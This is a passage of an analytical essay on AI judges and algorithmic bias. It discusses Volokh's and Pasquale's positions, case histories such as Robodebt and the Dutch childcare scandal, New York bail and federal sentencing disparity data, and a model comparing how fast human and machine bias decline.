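Even a fault that is easy to fix remains until someone notices it. The Dutch probation service took about seven years to correct the swapped formulas in OxRec, although the repair was simple. Suppliers replace language models far more often, but that does not guarantee improvement, since newer models were not significantly less biased in Hu and colleagues' tests.

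*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes routinely replacing AI judges after three years, about as long as people keep a computer. Human evaluators would then compare written opinions from the available programs and choose the program whose opinions were most persuasive. The evaluators could serve staggered 18-year terms, so that the law would follow lasting changes in attitudes without reacting to every public scare.

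This directly answers Re and Solow-Niederman, because the people who choose the judge would change even if the program did not. Volokh adds that human courts can be slower to change, since influential judges tend to preserve the values they learned decades earlier.

Volokh's test is poorly suited to finding bias. Suppose a program gives rural defendants sentences 5 per cent longer than urban ones. A 42-month sentence can be just as well argued as a 40-month sentence, so an evaluator who reads one opinion at a time will not see the pattern. To find it, evaluators would also have to run the same file many times with one fact changed. Volokh suggests letting outsiders run the programs on their own test cases, so that an advocacy group could check for bias without asking the government. He also sees a risk that rich litigants could try thousands of versions of an argument until they found one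 that exploited a glitch.

#### Several programs voting

Volokh worries about monoculture too, mainly because a hacker or a clever litigant would gain far more from a weakness in a widely used program than from one judge's known prejudice. He suggests having questions of fact decided by a panel of separately written programs that must agree unanimously or by a large majority. Governments could use grants or competition law to keep several designs available.

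A panel helps less when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three programs are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and decide by simple majority. If their errors are independent, the panel is wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases. If instead a common flaw makes all three wrong together in 5 per cent of cases, and their remaining errors are independent, the panel is wrong in about 5.8 per cent of cases, although each program's error rate is still 10 per cent. Requiring unanimity would not catch the common flaw, because all three programs agree on the wrong answer.

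Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake. A court that uses one company's model to check drafts from another's could therefore get false reassurance. It would do better to choose models that share few errors on cases with known answers than to choose models from as many companies as possible.

#### Who decides on an update

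Volokh's panel would decide in public, but a court that rents a commercial language model may leave the decision to the supplier. Suppose two tenants with identical cases have hearings on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the model drafts a ruling for the tenant. The supplier replaces the model overnight, on Tuesday the new model drafts a ruling for the landlord, and the judge signs both. The outcomes differ even though the legislature has not changed the law and no court has overruled a precedent, and nobody has given a reason for the difference.

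An unannounced update is a problem even if it improves the system. When a legislature amends a statute, it publishes the new text and the date it takes effect. When an appeal court changes its position, it explains why, and people with similar cases can try to rely on the ruling. A defendant whom last month's version scored too high gets no such notice and stays in jail, even though later defendants benefit from the correction.

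Freezing the software would preserve its known faults. Re and Solow-Niederman describe the underlying conflict between the need to revise fast-moving technology often and the stability required by the rule of law. They also ask what might get lost when programmers translate a legal change into code. A court could reduce both problems by controlling which version of the software it uses. It would test each update on a fixed set of cases, publish the update's date and the changes in outcome, and notify people whose decisions would have been different under the new version. Notifying them is expensive, and it is impossible if the court has not kept the inputs from their cases.

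### How long four criticised systems lasted

Four well-known cases give some idea of how quickly criticism leads to change:

| System | Early documented criticism | Change | What forced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | August 2017, National Ombudsman | October 2019, end of automatic full repayment; January 2021, government resigned | Parents, journalists, members of parliament and a reversal by the highest administrative court |
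| Robodebt, Australia | Late 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019, end of debts based only on averaged income | A Federal Court case |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | October 2016, Lum and Isaac; May 2018, local activists | April 2020, police stopped using it | Budget pressure, according to the police chief |
| COMPAS, United States | 2007, a review for California's prison department; May 2016, ProPublica on race | July 2016, compulsory warnings in Wisconsin; still in use | Loomis's appeal, for the warnings |

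These systems are famous because they caused a scandal, so the dates cannot show how long a typical fault lasts. The systems are more useful for showing what made their faults hard to correct.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back whole years of childcare benefit, sometimes over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Officials chose which applications to check partly by using a risk model that counted non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

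The tax authority had already removed nationality from the model in 2018. The demand for full repayment lasted longer. Officials believed the statute required it, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. In this case the biased input was easier to remove than a harsh interpretation that human judges had settled on. But removing the model could not undo the damage it had done by directing suspicion at families who could not know why.

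Australia's Robodebt scheme involved an error that affected benefit recipients generally, not a bias against one ethnic group or sex. The government took people's annual income from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The system would treat the person as having failed to report A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights, and would calculate a debt.

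Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the rulings. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. It later agreed to refund or cancel the debts of more than 400,000 people.

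Officials could have stopped sending the letters on any day, but they had promised savings in the national budget, and admitting the error meant giving those up. This is the kind of lock-in Crootof describes, but it came from money and institutional pride, not from the code. A scheme that did the same faulty arithmetic on paper could have lasted just as long, though it would probably have reached fewer people.

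The Los Angeles police began testing PredPol, a crime-forecasting software program, in 2011. In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported that inconsistent data made it hard to tell whether the software reduced crime. A year later the police chief ended its use, citing the pandemic's strain on the budget. Activists had campaigned against the software, which may have made it easier to cut. The department could stop using it because no statute required the forecasts and officers could patrol without them. A bail tool that a state law requires, or one that has replaced the staff who used to interview defendants, would be harder to drop.

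American courts still use COMPAS, as Mystal notes, more than ten years after ProPublica's investigation. That fits premise 4, but continued use alone does not prove lock-in. Some courts may keep COMPAS because they find its scores useful and accept the argument from calibration. To show lock-in, a critic would need to find a court that judged COMPAS unfair but kept it because dropping it was too expensive. The Wisconsin court came closest, since it listed serious doubts about COMPAS and left it in place, but it did not find the tool biased.

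In all four cases, institutions caused most of the delay, as they did in Jeffrey Ewert's 18-year dispute over conventional prison questionnaires. Premise 4 is therefore plausible for public bodies that have committed to a system. There is much less support for the idea that AI is harder to change than other official practices.

### Retraining, expiry dates and budgets

Crootof recommends compulsory retraining, planned obsolescence and a dedicated budget for both. Each addresses a different obstacle and works poorly without the others.

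Retraining on recent data helps when conditions have changed, for instance when text reminders have reduced missed hearings. It doesn't correct for unequal arrests, which affect the new data as well as the old, and it can start a feedback loop if the model's decisions shaped the new data. A law that requires only that the model be retrained every two years could therefore renew a bias each time. The law should also require the court to compare the old and new versions' results for each group on the same cases before switching.

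An expiry date shifts the burden of proof from the critic to the court, because the tool is withdrawn unless the court can justify keeping it. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest combining expiry dates with measures of success chosen in advance, which would make it harder for a vendor to pick a favourable fairness measure afterwards. This safeguard is weakest at renewal, because an official with a backlog of cases and no alternative is likely to renew even a poor tool when the deadline arrives.

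A court therefore needs to budget for replacing a tool before the contract expires. Suppose a tool saves a court $500,000 a year and a replacement would cost $1.5 million. If the court sets aside $300,000 a year, it can afford to switch after five years and still keep $200,000 of the annual saving. If it spends the whole saving, it can't credibly threaten to switch when the contract expires, and the vendor knows this. The contract also has to let the court take its case data to a competitor.

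Courts cannot quickly replace judges and staff who know how to work without the tool, even if they have the money. A court could preserve that skill by sending a random tenth of its cases to judges who do not see the model's output. Those judges would stay in practice and could take over the next day if the tool expired or failed. Appeal courts could also compare their rulings with the model's drafts.

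## Whether comparison with human judges answers the argument

Keeping some human judges in practice is worth the money only if a court might one day want them back. Many supporters of AI adjudication doubt that it would. They argue that human judges are biased too, so a less biased machine is an improvement even if it is far from fair. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* gives the most demanding version of this argument, that AI only has to be better than human judgment, not perfect, and that if it is better, courts may be obliged to adopt it. On this view, finding bias in a tool proves very little unless the judges' bias is measured too.

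### Bail judges in New York

The most careful measurement is in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), which covers 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. Within the same courts and time periods, the gap was 6.8 percentage points. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in how defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated those differences by extrapolating from the most lenient judges, as in their work on algorithms.

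Their figures before the adjustment for court and time show how the calculation works:

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Judges released | 767 | 695 |
| Missed court or had a new arrest after release | 204 | 231 |
| Would have done so if judges had released everyone (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate for people who would misbehave | 59% | 53% |
| Release rate for people who would not | 86% | 82% |

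White defendants were more likely to be released in both of the last two rows. The average gap, weighted by the number of defendants in each row, is about 4.7 points, or 4.2 after adjusting for court and time. So about 62 per cent of the 6.8-point gap remains between defendants who would have behaved the same way if released.

That is the lowest of the paper's three main estimates; the other two are both 5.4 points. The disparity would vanish only if about 52 per cent of Black defendants would misbehave if released, rather than the estimated 44 per cent. The researchers also estimate that 87 per cent of the judges favoured white defendants to some degree. Closing the gap through releases alone would have meant freeing about 2,600 more Black defendants a year.

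This is strong evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show what the judges were thinking. The researchers measure disparate impact, so a judge who never considered race but relied on arrest records could still produce a gap. Records and charges seem to explain only a little of it, since controlling for them lowers the estimate by 0.7 points. Arnold and colleagues also find signs of both racial bias (prejudice or false stereotypes) and statistical discrimination (judging individuals by accurate group averages), but this finding depends on a further model of how judges decide, which needs stronger assumptions. The measure also counts any extra arrests caused by heavier policing as misconduct, so even a gap of zero would not prove that bail was fair.

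#### The same measure applied to a machine

Software compares less favourably with judges than the objection assumes. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the same measure to the same New York cases. The researchers trained a machine-learning model without race, ethnicity or gender and had it recommend release for 73 per cent of defendants, the rate at which the judges had released them. Its recommended release rates for white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct differed by 7.9 percentage points. The gap was 6.7 points for a simpler model, closer to the tools courts use, and 4.2 points for the judges.

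The judges' smaller disparity may partly reflect inconsistency rather than fairness, whereas a model uses the criminal record the same way every time. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would have no disparity on this measure but would jail many people needlessly. Still, the result shows that a tool that predicts better than judges and cannot see race is not necessarily less biased than they are.

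Other designs do better. In Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation, an algorithm constrained to release each racial group at the same rate still outperformed the judges, and Arnold and colleagues later removed the racial gap in a model's risk scores by correcting its inputs. The algorithms that beat human judges on bias are therefore ones that someone deliberately corrected, so a court cannot use their results to defend buying an uncorrected tool.

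### Federal sentences

The main American source on sentencing is the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), the agency that writes the federal sentencing guidelines. Its latest report on demographic differences covers more than 300,000 people sentenced in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. After controls for the available facts about the person and the offence, Black men's sentences were 13.4 per cent longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 11.2 per cent longer. Women's sentences were 29.2 per cent shorter than men's.

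Most of the racial difference arises when the judge chooses between prison and probation. Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely than white men to get probation. Among men sent to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7 per cent longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 1.9 per cent longer. The difference was concentrated in short terms. Black men's terms were 6.8 per cent longer than white men's among terms of up to 18 months, but about 1 per cent shorter among terms of more than five years. Hispanic women's sentences were 27.8 per cent longer than white women's overall, but 5.9 per cent shorter among those sent to prison.

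These figures measure judicial bias less directly than the New York ones. A lenient judge's decisions don't show what the right sentence would have been, so the analysis can only compare people whose recorded facts match. Carlton Reeves, who chairs the U.S. Sentencing Commission, said that missing data on decisions by police and prosecutors, and on other relevant parts of people's histories, limited what the study could show about causes. The missing facts could make the estimate too high or too low. If white defendants more often had a job or a treatment place that made probation sensible, the 13.4 per cent overstates the judges' bias. If prosecutors brought heavier charges against Black defendants for the same conduct, comparing people with equal charges understates the bias of the system as a whole.

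One earlier finding implicates judges more directly. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Sentencing Commission Finds Black Men Receive Longer Sentences Than White Men*, in fiscal years 2012 to 2016 Black men were 21.2 per cent less likely than white men to have a judge choose a sentence below the guidelines without a request from the prosecution. Prosecutors' requests cannot explain that difference, although their choice of charges might contribute to it.

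#### The judge a defendant happens to get

Judges also differ from one another. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from TRAC, a research centre that collects federal court records, compares judges who share a courthouse and so should see similar cases. In half of the 159 courthouses, judges' median prison sentences differed by 16 months or more, and in five courthouses by more than 60 months. In seven, the medians matched exactly. TRAC accepts that special circumstances, such as a judge handling an unusual share of serious cases, might account for some of the differences.

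This lottery is a serious fault, but like a language model's unstable rulings, it is not in itself bias against a group. It is the fault that software seems best able to fix, provided that every court uses the same version and that version gives stable answers. Fixing it would not necessarily reduce group bias. A program that gave every white defendant five years and every Black defendant five and a half would remove the lottery but leave a 10 per cent racial gap.

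### Volokh's case for judging results

Volokh builds the objection into a general theory of when AI should judge. He would assess a program only by whether its decisions are good enough, regardless of how it reaches them. His test is named after John Henry, the American folk hero and railway worker who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers each complete the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human in the pool it would replace. A program proposed as a trial judge is compared with trial judges, and one proposed for the Supreme Court is compared with experienced appellate judges.

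The program would first draft opinions for human judges. If they kept finding its drafts persuasive, the court would let it decide cases itself, which would also remove whatever prejudice the human reviewer was adding. It would be tested first in arbitration, because businesses can agree to an AI arbitrator long before the public would accept an AI judge in a criminal trial. Volokh thinks AI judges in the United States would require constitutional change.

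He applies the same reasoning to the qualities people value in a judge. He thinks an oath, a sense of honour and personal responsibility matter because they tend to produce fair decisions. If evaluators want compassion, they can grade for compassion, and it does not matter that the program feels none. He accepts that a program's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but replies that people often cannot tell why they believed one witness and not another. He expects some biases in AI judges to be too subtle to find, but says human judges also have hidden biases, which are usually harder to identify.

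It is sensible to require a comparison with human judges, since any other standard would compare the program with an imaginary judge. But a lower average error rate can hide a higher one for some groups. Suppose the human judges in a district wrongly decide 10 per cent of each group's cases. A program wrongly decides 5 per cent of cases for the majority, who bring 80 per cent of all cases, and 25 per cent for a minority, who bring the rest. Its overall error rate is 9 per cent, so it beats the judges, even though the minority's error rate has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. To prevent this, the program would have to pass the comparison separately for each group, on cases with known answers.

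The promotion step also has a weakness, because busy judges may accept poor drafts. Volokh's test could reveal this if the panel graded drafts before any judge approved them.

### Pasquale's case for human judgment

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argues in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) that good results are not enough, because legal decisions must also come with reasons, expressed in language by a person who is responsible for them. He says automation only moves responsibility from judges and lawyers to the people who write the code, even though software, which has no moods or personal loyalties, seems to suit the old ideal of "a rule of law, not of men". His example is a red-light camera that takes a fine straight from the driver's bank account, with no right of appeal. No official's prejudice affects the fine, but somebody still chose the rule, and the driver has nobody to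 argue with.

Part of the argument depends on what the rule of law requires. If it requires only that officials apply rules set in advance, a program satisfies it very well. Pasquale also relies on a fuller account, which American lawyers call the Legal Process conception. This account requires fair procedure, a link between law and reasonableness, review by a court, and a reasoned explanation of how existing law leads to the result in the case, which code that only decides the case does not provide.

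He finds support in the failure of The DAO, an investment fund run by computer code that was supposed to need no human managers. In 2016 someone exploited the code to take investors' money. Some enthusiasts argued that this person should keep the money because the code had allowed the transfer. The people behind the project reversed the transfer and explained why in ordinary language. People had to decide what to do when the program produced a result that most participants would not accept, and outsiders could assess their decision only because they gave reasons for it.

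Pasquale accepts some uses of software in law. He would let a chatbot issue fishing licences, and he favours tools that assist professionals over tools that replace them. He also acknowledges human failings, citing a study which found that judges in one American state gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after a prominent college football team unexpectedly lost.

That study is awkward for Pasquale's position. A duty to give reasons would not have exposed the effect, which researchers found through statistical analysis, because judges don't cite the home team's loss in their opinions. The more valuable part of his requirement is that a responsible person must answer for such effects once they are found. Its value in practice depends on whether anyone can make the judge answer, which *McCleskey* and judicial immunity make difficult in the United States.

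Volokh treats a judge's responsibility as a means to good decisions, while Pasquale treats it as part of what makes a decision legitimate. Better data on bias will not settle that disagreement, but their positions are closer in practice. Volokh expects AI judges to write more opinions than human judges, who often rule in a single line, because people will want to see arguments from a judge that has no character for them to trust. He also suggests that an all-human council could review an AI supreme court's most value-laden decisions.

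### How quickly each side improves

Volokh's test compares a program with a group of judges at a single moment. Re and Solow-Niederman worry about what happens afterwards, so a defender of the entrenchment argument can grant that the program starts out less biased and reply that human courts improve while the program stays the same.

Suppose a unit of bias stands for 100 people wrongly detained in a year. Human judges cause 10 units in the first year, and their bias falls by 5 per cent annually. A machine causes 6 units every year. After n years the totals are

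human judges: 200 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

machine: 6 × n

After ten years, the judges' annual harm has fallen to about 6 units, the same as the machine's. By then the judges have caused about 80 units in total and the machine 60. The judges cause less harm than the machine each year after that, and the two totals meet at about 138 around year 23. The judges' total can never exceed 200, while the machine's passes 200 in its 34th year and keeps growing.

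The outcome is very sensitive to the two rates of change:

| Human judges | Machine | Yearly levels meet after about | Totals meet after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 5% a year | Stays at 6 | 10 years | 23 years |
| Fall 2% a year | Stays at 6 | 25 years | 57 years |
| Stay at 10 | Stays at 6 | never | never |
| Fall 5% a year | Falls 5% a year | never | never |
| Fall 5% a year | Cut to 3 after five years | 23 years | 58 years |
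| Fall 5% a year | Rises 3% a year through a feedback loop | 6 years | 14 years |

If human bias does not fall, the machine stays ahead permanently, and its lead after 23 years is 92 units. It also stays ahead permanently if the developer corrects it as fast as the judges improve. A single correction that halves its bias after five years delays the point where the totals cross by more than three decades. The reply therefore succeeds only when people can improve the judges but cannot or do not improve the machine. These are the conditions stated in premises 3 and 4, so those premises still matter in a comparison with human judges, because they determine which row of the table applies to a court.

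A court could also use the machine for ten years and then return to its judges, an option the table leaves out. After 23 years the total harm would be about 118 units, compared with 138 for either the judges or the machine throughout. A court that cannot switch back would miss this reduction of 20 units. The reduction assumes that judges keep improving while the machine decides most of the cases, which is doubtful if they have stopped judging.

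#### Whether human bias is falling

A steady fall of 5 per cent a year is an optimistic assumption about human judges. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that the gap between Black and white men's federal prison sentences widened between 2005 and 2012, because sentences became more lenient and white men benefited more. The Sentencing Commission still found differences in the latest period it studied. It refined its methods between reports, so a change in its headline percentages would not by itself show a trend.

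Replacing judges may not reduce bias as expected. In New York, newly appointed bail judges had smaller racial disparities than their colleagues. But the average disparity was larger, at 6.1 points, in the second half of the cases each judge heard during the study, and Arnold and colleagues suggest that it may grow with experience. If so, new judges are less biased partly because they are new. A more diverse bench is not certain to reduce bias either. Crow and Goulette (2025) note in *U.S. District Court Judicial Diversity* that decades of research on whether judges' race and sex affect outcomes such as sentences have produced mixed results.

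Differences between judges can shrink quickly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) measured how far judges in 30 cities departed from their city's average. Law360 reports that the spread in Oklahoma City fell from 32.1 percentage points in 2005–07 to 6.9 in 2011–17. The number of judges analysed there also fell, from seven to six, so one unusual judge leaving could account for much of the change. Even if judges do come to agree more, that doesn't show they have become fairer, since they can converge on a shared bias.

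The evidence on machines is no more reassuring, since the Dutch probation service used the wrong formulas for years. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* raises the possibility that algorithms will fall behind as human discrimination declines, and answers that people can instruct an algorithm to produce whatever outcome they consider morally desirable. That is true, but someone has to give the instruction. Nobody has measured how quickly bias changes in a court that uses AI and in a comparable court that does not, so any confident claim that humans or machines correct themselves faster is a guess.

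### What the totals leave out

Adding up units of bias treats all harm as interchangeable. A hundred extra months in prison count the same whether a hundred people serve one month each or ten people serve ten months each, and whether or not those ten belong to the same group.

Concentration matters especially when every court uses the same tool. Human judges vary, so a defendant from a disfavoured group has some chance of drawing a fair one, and the next judge may see the case differently. A shared program disadvantages the same group in every courtroom, and its members cannot escape by appealing or moving to another county. This gives them good reason to think that the legal system is not theirs, even if the average harm is smaller. The New York figures weaken this point, however. If 87 per cent of judges lean the same way, most Black defendants who draw a different judge still face the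 same disadvantage, though its size varies.

A shared program also concentrates power. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes this as a greater long-term danger than discrimination, because a government that controlled an advanced AI judiciary could undermine judicial independence and the separation of powers. Influencing hundreds of separate judges is harder, although politicians who appoint judges do try to influence them.

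The right to reasons from an accountable person cannot be counted in the totals. How much bias a court should accept to preserve it depends on what is at stake. For a disputed parking fine, most people would probably take the quicker and less biased program. Someone facing years in prison has a much stronger claim to hear the reasons from a person who had the power to decide otherwise. That person must actually make the decision, because a judge who signs a program's draft unread gives the defendant the program's bias without Pasquale's safeguard. The right also belongs to the defendant, so a court should hesitate to invoke it against defendants who would prefer the less biased program.

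Waiting also harms people. In the first row of the table, a legislature that refuses the machine accepts about 20 extra units of harm over ten years, or 2,000 more wrongful detentions. Lower bias in the 2040s will not give those people their time back. A legislature that adopts an unchangeable machine spares them but shifts the harm to later defendants. By year 23 the totals are equal, but different people have suffered. The earlier harm should count for somewhat more because it depends on levels of bias that researchers can measure today, while the later harm depends on two forecasts. That favours using a machine that has proved less biased, for a limited period and with judges ready to take over. It does not favour a tool like the uncorrected New York model, which starts out more biased than judges.

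The urgency supports correcting human judges as well as adopting software. Arnold and colleagues also simulated a policymaker setting release quotas by race for the bail judges with the largest estimated disparities. The average disparity fell by 36 per cent, and quotas for all the judges almost eliminated it. Race-based quotas would face at least as much legal difficulty as a race-conscious algorithm, and the simulation assumes that judges comply. But courts can use the same records to correct an algorithm and to identify the judges who most need correcting, and they could begin by showing each judge their own figures.
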